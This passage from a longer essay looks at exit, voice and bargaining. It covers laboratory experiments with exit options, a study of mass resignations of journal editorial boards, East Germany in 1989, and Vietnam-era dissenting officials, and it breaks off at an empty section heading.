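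Critch considers this almost the same concept as the line in a Cartesian frame, but he wants it to include living systems that don't behave much like agents, such as a country with a divided government. He also wants to allow for boundaries that stretch or let things through over time, whereas Cartesian frames assume a fixed one. A ministry has this kind of changing boundary, since it has staff on secondment, consultants, and former officials who stay in contact with their successors.

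Critch proposes using boundaries to fill a gap in bargaining theory. Utility scales have no natural zero, because replacing every utility x with ax + b, for any positive a, describes the same preferences. So Nash's solution needs to measure each side's gains from a fixed disagreement point, which is what they get if talks fail. Critch points out that this often depends on what people did during the talks. Someone who receives an unacceptable threat in a business negotiation may call the police instead of just going home. A fallback is therefore constant only if something protects it, and each side needs "a safe/protected/stable place to walk away to", which for many people is their home.

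Critch suggests finding the disagreement point by asking what protections exist before the bargaining starts. There may be a strong physical boundary that each side can withdraw behind, or a social convention that protects a weaker boundary. If there is neither, one can ask whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew which side they would be on. He labels this proposal "research ideas" and calls his account of existing bargaining theory uncontroversial.

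The official's fallback is the university job, and its value to her depends on whether the minister can interfere with it. In the earlier bargain over 100, Nash's solution gave 65 to someone with a disagreement point of 30. If the minister can telephone the university and have her offer made worse, lowering her disagreement point to 10, she gets 10 plus half of 90, which is 55. The minister gains 10, though the total to be divided hasn't grown. This follows Critch in treating whatever people get after talks fail as the disagreement point. Under the outside option principle, the call would matter only if her offer had been worth more than 50. Rules that stop a former employer from interfering with a pension or a reference therefore strengthen the bargaining position of members who haven't left and may never leave.

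The minister has a boundary too, and the official crosses it if she publishes confidential drafts. In a comment on the post, Vladimir Nesov suggests that when one side breaks through a boundary, the two may start bargaining again behind a tighter, less comfortable one, and keep escalating this way. If an official leaked a draft and the minister sued her, they might still settle, but both would be bargaining from worse positions than before.

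Another commenter, Jan Kulveit, objected that Critch had overlooked a lot of research on how living systems maintain boundaries. Critch replied that these ideas hadn't properly reached economics and game theory, which seems fair. A bigger difficulty for the official is that she and the minister are quarrelling over the clinics, not over her home or his. If they fail to agree and each is left to "do your own thing", as Critch puts it, the minister may close the clinics. The disagreement point could have forty clinics open or none, depending on who has the right to close them. The patients have the most to lose, but they aren't part of the negotiation.

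## Laboratory experiments with an option to leave

We can't observe the same official in the same situation both with and without the option of leaving the ministry for a university job, but laboratory experiments can approximate that comparison. Experimenters pay volunteers according to how they play a game, give only some of them the option to leave, and compare how the two groups behave. If the groups are otherwise alike, the option to leave explains the difference.

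### Bargaining with somewhere else to go

The agreements in the experiment by Binmore and colleagues fitted the outside option principle better than the conventional method. But an option worth only 30 out of 100 is a weak test of the principle, because people who simply like equal shares would also settle at about 50. An option worth 60 is a stronger test, because a bargainer who insists on equal shares will offer 50, and the person with the option will leave.

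In a later experiment, *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied several conditions, including the outside options, how much delay reduced the money, and who moved first. The data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and the players often wasted some of what they could have shared. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Behaviour still shifted in the predicted direction when a change in conditions changed the prediction.

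Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, studied disagreement points, the payoffs bargainers receive if they reach no deal, instead of outside options. Participants had to earn these payoffs. About a quarter of the time, one bargainer's disagreement payoff was more than half the total, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than no deal. Even so, bargainers exploited strong positions less than the theory predicts.

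A good job offer should therefore improve an official's terms, but probably by less than the calculated amount. The outside option principle seems more reliable as a reason not to count on a mediocre offer than as a prediction of what a minister will concede.

### Whether cooperators leave first

Hirschman feared that the members a declining organisation most needs are the first to leave. Orbell, Schwartz-Shea and Simmons (1984) tested a version of this in *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?*, using a prisoner's dilemma that players could leave.

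It is easiest to see why cooperators might leave first with the payoffs from a later experiment. Two players get 5 each if both cooperate and lose 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator loses 6. Anyone who leaves gets 0. Let p be the chance that the other player cooperates. Staying is then worth

5p − 6(1 − p) = 11p − 6

to someone who intends to cooperate, and

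7p − (1 − p) = 8p − 1

to someone who intends to defect. A cooperator who cares only about money should stay if p is above 6/11, or about 55 per cent, while a defector should stay if it is above one in eight. If p is 40 per cent, the cooperator expects to lose 1.6 by staying and the defector expects to gain 2.2. The cooperators should leave and the defectors should remain, with nobody left to exploit.

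Orbell and his co-authors made this prediction, but it failed. Cooperators left no more often than defectors, and there was some evidence that defectors left more often. Cooperators were more optimistic about how many others would cooperate, which would raise their p, but the researchers rejected this explanation. Their data suggested instead that cooperators often stayed when they would have gained by leaving, out of the same concern for the group that presumably made them cooperate.

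This is close to what Hirschman meant by loyalty. It helps a group that depends on its conscientious members, but those members lose by staying. The experiment tested only part of Hirschman's claim. The parents in his example were valuable to the school because they complained well, and someone who pays her share into a common fund may not be good at complaining.

Hauk and Nagel (2000), in *Choice of Partners in Multiple Two-Person Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, point out a weakness in how Orbell and his co-authors identified cooperators. Participants first chose whether to cooperate and then whether to play. The first choice had no consequences for those who left, so they had little reason to choose truthfully.

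Hauk and Nagel found a way round this, using the payoffs given above. First-year students in Barcelona played in sessions of seven, each facing the other six separately for ten rounds, and then began again with new identities, ten times in all. Three sessions played under each of three rules. Under the first, nobody could leave. Under the second, a pair avoided the game only if both wanted to. Under the third, either could refuse. (The data for the first and third rules came from an earlier study by Hauk.)

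| Rule | Cooperated | Defected | Did not play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can leave | 36% | 64% | n/a |
| Leaving needs both players | 38% | 26% | 36% |
| Either player can leave | 25% | 20% | 54% |

The second rule forced some people to play after they had tried to leave. Hauk and Nagel found that these people defected 81 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had chosen to play.

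That agrees with the 1984 result, but it doesn't show that the people who leave are selfish. These students met the same partner ten times and knew what that partner had done. A student whose partner cheated in round three has a reason to avoid round four, and to defect if she has to play it. Most students also treated some partners differently from others, even in the first round, before they knew anything about them. Many of those who tried to leave may have been willing to cooperate until their partner cheated.

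The table also shows an advantage in making exit slightly difficult. When both players had to agree to leave, defection fell by more than half and cooperation held steady. When either player could leave alone, pairs broke up before they could restore cooperation. Hauk and Nagel explain that once a partner has left, a player cannot win them back by cooperating.

### On the run between groups

In these games, people who left received a fixed sum and had no other group to cooperate with. Ehrhart and Keser (1999), in *Mobility and Cooperation*, instead let participants join another group or start one.

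Ninety students at the University of Karlsruhe played in ten separate populations of nine, starting in groups of three. In each of 30 rounds, a player received 10 tokens to keep or put into the group's common fund. A kept token was worth 1 to its owner, while a token in the fund paid every member of the group, including the giver, an amount that fell from 0.65 in a group of two to 0.33 in a group of nine. So a player always earned more by keeping a token, but the group earned more in total if she gave it, and large groups could gain the most. From the second round, players could see what each group had contributed before deciding whether to move. Moving cost 5, half the value of a round's tokens. Players were anonymous, couldn't talk, and earned an average of about 30 German marks for two hours.

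Suppose three members each give everything and get 18 each. If a fourth player joins and gives nothing, the three get 16.5 each, because the return per token is lower in a larger group. The newcomer gets 26.5, or 21.5 after paying to move, compared with 10 in a group where nobody gives. If the newcomer had given everything too, each of the four would have received 22, before his moving cost.

The players behaved much as one would expect from these numbers. Groups with high contributions attracted new members, but contributions then tended to fall and members began to leave. There were about 41 moves in each population, and no stable communities formed. Ehrhart and Keser describe the more cooperative players as "on the run" from the less cooperative ones, who kept following them.

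Generous players did not move more often than selfish ones, which fits the 1984 finding, but they moved at a different stage. They tended to leave large groups for small ones, while selfish players tended to join groups that had already grown. A player's average contribution had a correlation of 0.415 with the size of the groups that player left and −0.390 with the size of the groups joined, where 1 or −1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

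The second correlation may be partly due to the cost of giving. Giving away a token costs the giver 0.35 in a group of two and 0.67 in a group of nine, so people in small groups had more reason to be generous. The first correlation is harder to explain this way, since generous players were leaving the groups where giving cost most.

Players founded 32 new groups, and in 21 of them the founder put every token into the fund while still alone. This brought no immediate benefit, because a lone player gets back only 0.7 for each token and nobody else gains. Ehrhart and Keser interpret it as a signal to others that the founder was willing to cooperate. It is the closest these experiments come to vocal leaving, since the founder pays 5 to go and gives up another 3 to show the people left behind what kind of group they could join.

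Players contributed an average of 5.17 tokens out of 10. Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, count this as a positive effect of free movement because self-interested players should contribute nothing. Cinyabuguma and colleagues (2005) count it as a failure because free-riders could join any group and cooperators had no protection from them. We can't tell from this experiment who is right, because all the players could move freely and there was no comparison group. People in similar experiments without movement also contribute more than nothing.

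*Mobile Social Dilemmas in an Experiment*, a later study of the same problem, compared different levels of mobility. When people could move more easily, groups grew and declined faster, but the overall level of cooperation stayed the same. Easier exit helped cooperators escape free-riders but also let free-riders catch up with them.

If a reformer leaves a bad institution and founds a better one that flourishes, people will want to join it for its salaries. Its founders will need a way to refuse them, which the players in Ehrhart and Keser's experiment didn't have.

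### Leaving as a threat

The freedom to leave might increase cooperation because cooperators choose to play with one another, or because free-riders fear their partners will leave. Nosenzo and Tufano separated these explanations in a game that each pair played only once. Each player had 20 tokens. A token kept was worth 3 points to its owner, and a token put in a common account was worth 2 points to each player. If both players kept everything, they got 60 points each, and if both contributed everything, they got 80 each.

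Some participants had to play. Others could decline before the game began, and a third group could withdraw after playing and seeing what their partner had contributed. If a participant declined or withdrew, both players got 61.

The option to decline at the start had no effect on contributions. Cooperators expected more cooperation from others than free-riders did, but neither this optimism nor being a cooperator made people more likely to enter. An earlier experiment by Orbell and Robyn Dawes had found that an entry option helped, and nobody seems to know why the results differ. The option to withdraw afterwards raised contributions. Participants who withdrew did so mainly to retaliate against free-riders, and others seem to have expected this.

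The payoffs made the threat credible. Suppose one player shares all 20 tokens and her partner shares none. She gets 40 and he gets 100. If she withdraws, she gains 21 and he loses 39. He has to share at least 11 tokens to make staying better for her than leaving. If he shares exactly 11, she gets 62 and he gets 89. She has a good enough alternative to staying, and he needs her to stay. The same two conditions gave the official influence in Clark, Golder and Golder's game.

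Withdrawing in the experiment cancelled everything the free-rider had gained. Few resignations do this, because an official who resigns can't take back the fifteen years of work she has already done for the minister. Her position is closer to the experiment when she refuses to sign a report that needs her signature.

More cooperation among those who stay doesn't guarantee that people end up better off overall. In *Decision making in the prisoner's dilemma game*, Haesevoets, Bostyn and colleagues (2018) had the same participants play similar games with and without an exit. The two players' combined earnings were generally lower when there was an exit. Lower combined earnings aren't always a reason to remove the exit. With Hauk and Nagel's payoffs, a defector gains 7 and a cooperator loses 6, for a total of 1. If the cooperator leaves, the total falls to 0, but she avoids losing 6.

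People also leave when they have no such excuse. In experiments by Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017), pairs worked on a joint project whose results depended partly on luck, so neither person could be sure what the other had contributed. Pairs did better overall when leaving was difficult. When it was easy, too many people left, partly because they overestimated how likely their partner was to leave and didn't want to be left alone with the project. In Bednar's model, exit options do harm by weakening punishment, but in these experiments some of the harm came from people expecting to be abandoned.

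### Speaking as well as leaving

In most of these games, participants could protest only by defecting or leaving. In *Endogenous Sanctioning Institutions and Migration Patterns*, Cobo-Reyes, Katz and Meraglia let participants vote as well. They assigned people with different preferences to two groups, each with a common fund. In one version, participants could move between the groups and vote on whether their group should have sanctions. In the other, the experimenters gave sanctions to one group only. With voting, people sorted themselves between the groups more efficiently, earned more, had more equal earnings and moved less. Over time, they tended to vote for sanctions.

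So people who could change the rules had less need to leave. But voting also let both groups have sanctions, which may explain some of the improvement even if participants didn't care who chose the rules. Unlike an official's memo, the vote was also binding.

Laboratory experiments are also poorly suited to studying the gradual effects of membership. Nobody acquires a pension or comes to see the clinics as a line in a spreadsheet during a two-hour session, so an experimenter can't measure how much a year inside lowers someone's chance of leaving after bad news. A player who leaves takes her tokens with her and may set an example, but anonymous players can't lose a professional reputation or persuade the public by resigning in front of the press.

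In *Expectations, Wage Hikes, and Worker Voice*, Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham report a trial outside the laboratory, in Indian garment factories where workers' livelihoods were at stake. Just after a pay rise that had disappointed many of the workers, the researchers chose some of them at random to take an anonymous survey about their conditions, supervisors and job satisfaction. Those surveyed were afterwards less likely to quit or miss work than the others, and the effect was largest among the most disappointed. In an earlier version, Adhvaryu and colleagues (2017) reported that workers whose expectations were further from the actual rise were more likely to quit, and that the survey removed almost all of this extra quitting.

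Hirschman had argued that people who can speak are less likely to leave. Because workers were chosen for the survey at random, the result is good evidence that he was right, at least about these factories. It isn't evidence that speaking gave the workers any leverage. Answering a survey doesn't raise anyone's pay, yet it made the workers more willing to stay in the job that had disappointed them. A minister who wanted to keep his statisticians and still close the clinics might therefore benefit from asking them what they thought of the plan, whether or not he meant to consider their answers.

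## Records of mass departures

The garment workers who answered a survey had kept their jobs, and the players in laboratory games had no public audience, so researchers have to use naturally occurring cases to learn what happens when a whole group leaves and says why. Academic journals are an unusually good source of such cases. A commercial publisher often owns a journal's title, but the journal's standing depends on its editors, who usually work for universities and can stop editing when they like. If they resign together over a dispute with the owner, the dispute often becomes public, and if they found a rival journal, anyone can see what they took with them.

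Retraction Watch, a website that reports on problems in scholarly publishing, keeps a list of these mass resignations. In *Owning What Can Quit*, Cumming (2026) coded all 57 cases listed from 2015 to 2026 and compared them with the predictions of a short model.

### What the owner gains and loses

In the model, the owner wants to replace the editor, perhaps to publish more papers. The owner gains G from the change and the board loses C, for instance because the journal becomes less respected. The board can put up with the change, or leave and start a successor. Starting a successor takes effort F, which includes finding a publisher, raising money and persuading colleagues to move. The successor takes a share θ of the old journal's reputation, R.

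Suppose the reputation is worth 10 to whoever holds it, C is 2 and F is 7. If θ is 0.6, a board that leaves gets 6 − 7 = −1, which is better than the −2 it gets by staying, so its threat to leave is credible. The owner would lose 6 if the board left, so an owner who gains 5 from the change will drop it when the board objects, but one who gains 8 will go ahead and lose the board. If θ is only 0.2, leaving is worth −5 to the board, so it stays and the owner can make the change. The owner gives way under much the same two conditions as the minister in the exit game, who yields only if the official would really leave and he needs her.

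An owner that knew all these numbers would never change its mind after the resignations, because it would have gone ahead only if the change was worth more to it than the board. But owners may misjudge F. An owner that gains 3 and stands to lose 6 will go ahead if it thinks the board is less than 50 per cent likely to leave, and sometimes it will be wrong. It can then try to win the editors back before their successor journal starts. If it loses 1 by backing down, through embarrassment and broken promises to the new editors, backing down is worthwhile only if it recovers more than 4 of the 6. If the quarrel is about a single paper and the owner gains only 0.5 by standing firm, it needs to recover only more than 1.5.

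Cumming therefore expects owners to back down before anyone resigns or not at all, except in small disputes.

### How owners responded

Owners changed course after a mass resignation in three of the 57 cases, all about individual papers. *Scientific Reports* later retracted a disputed paper, and *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* took more than two years to retract several. *Third World Quarterly* withdrew an essay but gave threats against its editor as the reason, so the resignations may have had little influence on the withdrawal. In 19 cases the owner had removed or replaced an editor, or declined to renew a contract, and it never reversed that decision after the board resigned.

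That is discouraging for anyone who hopes that resigning will change a leadership's mind, although with only 19 cases the true rate of reversal could still be as high as about one in seven. The contrast with smaller disputes is much less certain, because only three of the other 38 cases ended in a reversal, and a gap of that size would often arise by chance. Cumming marks another four of the 57 as unclear on whether the owner changed the disputed decision. One of them, the *Journal of Biogeography*, is among the 19, though the main dispute there was about fees.

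In one documented case, an owner backed down over an appointment before anyone had resigned. In 2018 Wiley, which owned the *European Law Journal*, tried to appoint new chief editors without consulting the board. After a public protest, it agreed to an open competition run by representatives of the board. Nobody has documented whether the board members had threatened to resign. Wiley still owned the journal, and two years later the members resigned over the terms of a new contract. A new journal, *European Law Open*, followed.

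### Whether the board has somewhere to go

Departing editors or their scholarly society launched or planned a successor in 25 of the 57 cases. How often they did so depended on who owned the old title.

| Owner of the title | Cases | Successor launched or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher, with a scholarly society attached | 7 | 6 |
| Publisher, with no society | 38 | 17 |
| Scholarly society | 8 | 1 |
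| Independent or unclear | 4 | 1 |

A society that treats a publisher's journal as its own can leave with the board, which raises θ, and help run the new journal, which lowers F. The editors who left Wiley's *Indoor Air* in 2022, for example, had a society-owned successor, *Indoor Environments*. After adjusting for the field, the period and whether the owner had replaced an editor, Cumming estimates that having an attached society made a successor to a publisher's journal 43 percentage points more likely. If the society owns the title, it keeps the name when the editors leave, and a successor was 24 points less likely.

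The 43-point estimate is uncertain because two of the six successors in the first row are still only plans, including the one to *Design Studies*, whose editors left in 2023. If Cumming counts only journals that have started, the estimate falls to 18 points and could easily be chance. A stronger result is that successors followed in 3 of 19 cases in medicine and the life sciences, where non-profit hosts are scarce, compared with 22 of 38 elsewhere. This difference remains under the stricter count.

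The editors who left the *Review of Social Economy* are the only ones planning a successor to a society's own journal. Retraction Watch's *Editors of economics journal resign after association renews Taylor & Francis contract* (2026) reports that 41 editors and advisers resigned because they feared the publisher would come to rely wholly on fees from authors. The association that owns the journal denies that this is the plan. The editors had fallen out with both the association and the publisher, so they could hardly expect the association to help them start a new journal.

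Cumming also predicted that editors would leave more often as non-profit platforms made successor journals cheaper to start. The data do not support this. Successors followed in 8 of 18 cases before 2023 and 17 of 39 from then on, which is 44 per cent in both periods. A larger share of the new journals now have non-commercial hosts, 13 of 15 since 2023 compared with 5 of 8 before. The model is consistent with a flat rate, because an owner who sees that its board could easily leave may avoid provoking it. But it would also have been consistent with a rise or a fall, so this was not a severe test.

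Departing editors also leave the journal's official ranking behind, because ranking lists grade titles rather than editors. Universities use these lists to decide whom to hire and promote, so an author who follows the editors to an unranked journal may have a weaker case for promotion. A strong society can help a new journal earn a ranking sooner. The European Economic Association broke with Elsevier's *European Economic Review* over its price and launched its own journal in 2003. By 2010 an influential British guide graded the new journal one step above the old one. Even so, two former editors could join it only after the non-compete clauses in their Elsevier contracts had expired.

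*Finance Research Letters* had no such society when Elsevier declined to renew its founding editor's contract in 2014. Several board members resigned individually, nobody founded a successor journal, and the new editors set out to attract many more submissions. Over the next four years the journal's output rose about 3.8-fold relative to comparable journals, with no clear change in citations per paper. Output had already doubled in the old editor's last year, so the new editors may not have caused all of the growth. Elsevier's stated reason for not renewing the contract was a ten-year limit on chief editors. Yet of 26 Elsevier editors who had served that long at some point between 2010 and 2015, only eight left in those years, and Cumming found the limit cited for just one of the eight. He suspects that owners enforce such rules where the board is weak or the gain is large, but he documents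 only one example.

### Leaving together

The analysis so far has treated the board as a single decision-maker. Cumming also considers a board whose members decide separately, and shows that the same people could all leave or nearly all stay, depending on what they expect one another to do.

Members' expectations about whether a successor will work can determine whether it does. Suppose a board has ten members and a successor needs at least six of them. Each member gains 3 from a place on a working successor and loses 1 by staying under the new policy. One member loses 0.5 by moving, eight lose 2 each and the last loses 5. If everyone expects the successor to work, the eight leave, because they get 3 − 2 = 1 by leaving and −1 by staying. The member who loses only 0.5 by moving also leaves, so nine go and the successor works. If everyone expects it to fail, the eight stay, because they would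 get −2 by leaving and −1 by staying. Only the member who loses 0.5 by moving resigns, and the successor fails.

If one of the eight thinks there is a probability p that enough others will leave, leaving is worth 3p − 2 to her. This is better than −1 when p is above one third. A public letter signed by most of the board could raise p above that level.

A society could remove all doubt by promising to publish the successor journal however few people join it. The eight would then get 1 by leaving whatever the others did, and nine members would go. This partly answers Schoppa's complaint that formal models ignore how people manage to organise, since an outside body can partly replace trust. It assumes that the new journal would be worth as much with one former board member as with nine.

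Cumming infers that we should expect either almost all of a board to leave or only a trickle, and he uses *Games and Economic Behavior*, a leading game theory journal owned by Elsevier, to illustrate the first outcome. In late July 2026, Elsevier told the editor-in-chief, Hervé Moulin, that it would not renew his contract. Moulin, Bikhchandani and colleagues (2026) wrote to the journal's advisory editors that Elsevier had cited "closer alignment with Elsevier strategic priorities and publishing policies" and had begun looking for new editors without involving the board. All seven editors had resigned by 14 August, with three months' notice. By 19 August, 58 of the 62 advisory editors had also resigned, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of economics journal resign after Elsevier doesn’t renew EIC’s contract*. Elsevier replied that it had wanted to involve Moulin in choosing a successor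 and that he had withdrawn from the discussions.

The editors may not have faced much of a collective action problem, though one reader commented on the site that the editors of a game theory journal would of course solve one. In Cumming's model, the society's promise matters because it comes before anyone leaves. But Retraction Watch's *Game theory society yanks support for journal after Elsevier fails to renew* (2026) reports that on 9 October, seven weeks after the advisory editors had left, the society announced that it would cut its ties. The seven editors' letter had asked the advisory editors to stay on for the notice period, not to walk out. A simpler explanation is that the advisory editors had little to lose by leaving, because they would keep their university posts. In the board of ten, if everyone lost 0.5 by moving, all ten would go even if they expected no successor.

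The Game Theory Society's association with the journal ended on 15 November. The society has said it is exploring an open-access journal of its own, but in early December its *Journals* page still listed no successor. Elsevier keeps the journal's title, back issues and place on the ranking lists.

Two journals are too few to establish that departures come in only two sizes, and Cumming did not record what share of each of the 57 boards left. More than 30 editors and advisers resigned from the *Journal of Economic Surveys* in 2024 without founding anything. A list of mass resignations will also omit most cases in which people left a few at a time.

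### What the list leaves out

A more serious problem for anyone thinking of threatening to resign is that the list leaves out boards whose threats worked. Suppose forty boards had threatened to resign over a new editor, thirty had won, and the other ten had lost and left. The list would include only those ten, and a researcher would find no reversals among them. It also leaves out boards that threatened, lost and stayed. Cumming recognises this, and his most striking example of a threat that worked before anyone left is from outside publishing: the letter from OpenAI's staff in November 2023. His evidence supports a warning that resigning seldom reverses a decision, but it doesn't show how often threatening to resign does.

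The list isn't complete even for resignations. It depends on press coverage and starts in 2015, so it omits cases such as *Labor History*. That journal's whole board of more than forty resigned in 2003 and launched a rival with Duke University Press, according to the Open Access Directory's *Journal declarations of independence*. Cumming's 57 also don't include a French journal on corporate responsibility whose 15 editors all resigned after a company based in China bought it, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of French journal on corporate responsibility resign after ownership transfer* (2026).

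Cumming coded the cases himself, starting from first drafts by Anthropic's AI model Claude. He discloses that he was one of the three editors Elsevier installed at *Finance Research Letters*, and that he has since had a dispute with Elsevier over another matter. This history could bias him in either direction. Any bias probably has little effect on the count of reinstated editors, which takes little judgment to code. It could have more effect on how he coded who owned a title, which he had to infer in 22 of the 57 cases, or what started a quarrel.

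All 57 cases also come from one industry, whose members can afford to leave. The official who resigns from the health ministry loses her salary, and she and her colleagues can't set up a second one for patients to switch to. If owners don't give way to people who can leave with part of the business, a minister seems even less likely to reinstate a policy once its defenders have gone. He might still respond to what they tell parliament, though the model has no close equivalent to this.

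### East Germany in 1989

East Germany was unusual in having a rival state that would take in all its citizens. West Germany gave them citizenship automatically, and they could keep their language and much of their culture. Gehlbach draws on a 1993 essay by Hirschman to argue that the option of leaving had weakened protest for decades. Even after the Berlin Wall went up, at least 10,000 people a year left for the West, including opponents whom the government had pushed out. Those who remained had seen the violent suppression of the 1953 uprising, and they had no equivalent of Poland's Catholic Church to help them organise.

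In East Germany in 1989, departures and protests grew together. Tens of thousands of people left through Hungary after it opened its western border, while many who stayed joined street protests. The Wall fell in November. On 7 December the government began talks with the opposition, and they soon agreed on free elections. Under the hydraulic model in Hirschman's 1970 book, in which exit relieves the pressure that leads to protest, the departures should have weakened the protests. In 1993 he asked how exit and voice could work "hand in glove" after undermining each other for forty years.

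In his revised view, people who stay can also learn from departures. When the government could no longer stop a mass flight, those who remained could infer that its authority was failing more generally. Other scholars add that East Germans had been afraid to complain to one another, so the flight also showed them how many of their neighbours were unhappy. Gehlbach also mentions that as more people left, those more attached to the place felt a growing duty to speak up.

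Gehlbach's own model contains no such signals, but it can still produce a sudden protest. Citizens organise when the burden of doing so is less than half the surplus from staying together. As an invented example, suppose staying together is worth 1 in total, and that before 1989 the citizens and the government would each have got 0.3 if the citizens had left. The surplus was then 0.4, so organising would have gained the citizens 0.2, and they did not organise because the burden, including the risk of prison, was 0.5. Easier exit raises the citizens' payoff from leaving to 0.5, which cuts the gain from organising to 0.1. But if the exodus also lowers the government's payoff to 0.1, the gain returns to 0.2. If the Soviet Union's failure to intervene in Poland and Hungary then convinces people that protest is safer, and the burden falls to 0.15, they organise. Gehlbach considers the lower burden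 the most obvious explanation. It is plausible, but a large enough fall in the burden would explain a protest anywhere.

In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder explain East Germans' decades of silence by an exit that was not good enough. In the exit game, people who can't credibly threaten to leave stay silent whether or not the government needs their support. Most observers had instead taken the silence as a sign that the government was stable and could do without that support. Gehlbach explains the silence partly by an exit that was better than in neighbouring countries. East Germany fits both accounts, since its people had a better place to go than Poles did but might die trying to reach it. Knowing whether protest rose or fell as more people left would help to choose between them.

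In 2003, the sociologists Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim compared East German counties and municipalities to see how departures related to protest. According to Gehlbach's summary, they found an upside-down U, in which more departures went with more protest up to a point and with less protest beyond it.

Some invented figures show how this could happen. A town has 1,000 discontented people. If 50 leave, one in ten of the other 950 may decide the government is weak enough to defy, which makes 95 protesters. If 300 leave, half of the remaining 700 may decide the same, which makes 350. If 800 leave, there can be at most 200 protesters. On this account, the first departures encourage protest, as Hirschman argued in 1993, and the last ones weaken it, as he argued in 1970. The local comparisons can't prove this, because people may also have left towns where protest seemed hopeless. But the same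 could happen in a ministry, where two or three resignations might embolden the other statisticians and twenty might leave nobody to organise.

Schoppa expects leaders to respond least when exit is neither easy nor impossible, which looks like the opposite of Pfaff and Kim's curve. Gehlbach points out that Pfaff and Kim counted protest, while Schoppa, writing about Japan, asked whether policy changed. A town in the middle of the range could have the largest protests without any change in policy.

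### Whether field tests have improved

In 2000, after three decades of research applying Hirschman's ideas, Keith Dowding and his co-authors reviewed the results and were disappointed by how little support they found. Gehlbach quotes their conclusion that "a more rigorous methodology is required" to test how exit and voice are related. He attributes much of the confusion to the lack of a formal model. Without one, researchers disagreed about when leaving should replace protest and when it should strengthen it, and those who found either effect could claim to agree with Hirschman.

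Much of the research had also covered only one side of the relationship. A popular approach is to sort the reactions of unhappy lovers, employees or residents into exit, voice, loyalty and neglect, then look for personality traits that go with each. Clark, Golder and Golder object that this leaves out the other party. Whether an official writes a memo may well depend on her temperament, but it also depends on how she expects the minister to respond.

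Later studies have done better on some of these points. A relationship shaped like an upside-down U could explain why earlier researchers found exit and voice working together in one place and against each other in another. The trial in the Indian garment factories used random selection. Cumming recorded what both the owners and the editors did, and used a model to make falsifiable predictions about both. But his clearest results concern where people go after they leave.

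None of these studies measures how often leaders privately give in to threats to leave. A researcher would need the letters that boards and publishers exchange before anyone resigns, including those from disputes that never became public. A publisher that has backed down has little reason to release them, since other boards would learn that threatening to resign can work.

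## Cases from governments and AI companies

Cumming could count the editors who resigned from a journal, but not those who meant to resign and then came to agree with the owner. People who have worked inside a government or a company sometimes describe that kind of change in memoirs and articles. Each account relies on one person's memory, usually of events that turned out badly, but there is little other evidence about how years of membership change a dissenter.

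### The effectiveness trap

James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and then the White House from 1961 to 1966, while the United States moved from a limited role in Vietnam to a major war. He then left for Harvard, and in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) he asked what had happened to the officials who doubted the war.

Thomson thought many of them had been protecting their "effectiveness", a mixture of training, style and connections. Colleagues could damage it just by whispering that someone was losing it. To keep it, an official had to stay quiet in front of the president on some issues so that people would listen to him on later ones. The same reasoning applied to the later issues too, so he might never use the influence he had saved, much as the official in the ministry puts off her resignation from month to month. Thomson saw this in young officials and in rich, famous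 men whose place in history was secure.

The trap also discouraged officials from resigning, because they would lose whatever small chance they had of preventing a few bad things. Thomson suspected that officials were more reluctant to resign in Washington than in countries where a minister who resigns can return to a seat in parliament and keep arguing.

Some officials did speak up, and their colleagues made them feel at home, which Thomson calls the domestication of dissenters. When George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, began to express doubts, the others encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and asked him to give his view at each stage of the escalation. They could then feel that they had given his side a full hearing, and Thomson assumes that Ball felt he had fought for what was right. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter,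 his aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admits that he enjoyed being his own boss's "favorite dove".

Hirschman used Thomson's article in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* to explain why so few officials resigned in protest over Vietnam. Once a dissenter has a recognised role, his colleagues know what he will say and can discount it in advance. They let him say it on condition that he stays on the team, so he gives up his best weapon, the threat to resign. In the exit game, domestication would lower c, what an official loses by objecting, without making the minister any more likely to yield. If c fell to zero, the official with nowhere to go could object as often as she liked without losing anything, but her objections would have no effect.

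Hirschman also had a more sympathetic explanation. A customer who stops buying a bad product is rid of it, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it. As the policy gets worse, he may feel more strongly that he has to stay to prevent something even worse, and this feeling can be sincere while also being very convenient for his career.

The government also used its doubters to calm critics, which they were good at. Thomson's senior colleague, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his time on public relations, drafting the president's replies to prominent opponents and meeting delegations of angry Quakers and academics. His orders were to keep these people away from busy policy-makers, most of whom had no doubts. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question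 mark to the title. This seems a fair example of what More's Hythloday had warned about, that an honest adviser could end up as a cover for other people's wickedness.

Thomson also noticed how the work affected people's imaginations. At a meeting in late 1964 about how heavily to bomb and strafe, an assistant secretary of state said that the orchestration should be mainly violins, with occasional touches of brass. Thomson didn't fully grasp until he moved to Harvard that the students he taught might become numbers on the planners' charts. He believed he was seeing clearly again, and perhaps he was. But he had also changed colleagues, and living among people who opposed the war could have changed his views whether or not those people were right.

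Thomson also describes what a department was like after its dissenters had gone. During the anti-communist purges of the early 1950s, the State Department's East Asian bureau lost its best experts on China. In 1961 he found it the most rigid of the department's regional bureaus, and the new administration made almost no effort to bring the experts back. Diplomats in Saigon remembered how Senate committees had treated colleagues who reported frankly from China, so they wrote more cautiously.

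It is much harder to judge whether any particular doubter should have left. Thomson concedes that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent, or had left before he did in 1966. Nobody can compare Johnson's administration with an otherwise identical one that lacked Ball, so if a dissenter delays a disaster by six months, the record shows only that they failed to stop it.

Thomson ends with a story about Henry Stimson, a former secretary of war, who was asked how to bring peace to the world. He supposedly answered that you bring a few able men to Washington who believe peace is possible, work them until they no longer believe it, then throw them out and replace them. Stimson's remedy assumes that the work will change the members. It resembles the official's rule of leaving after two or three years, except that the leadership enforces the departure.

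### Insiders don't criticise insiders

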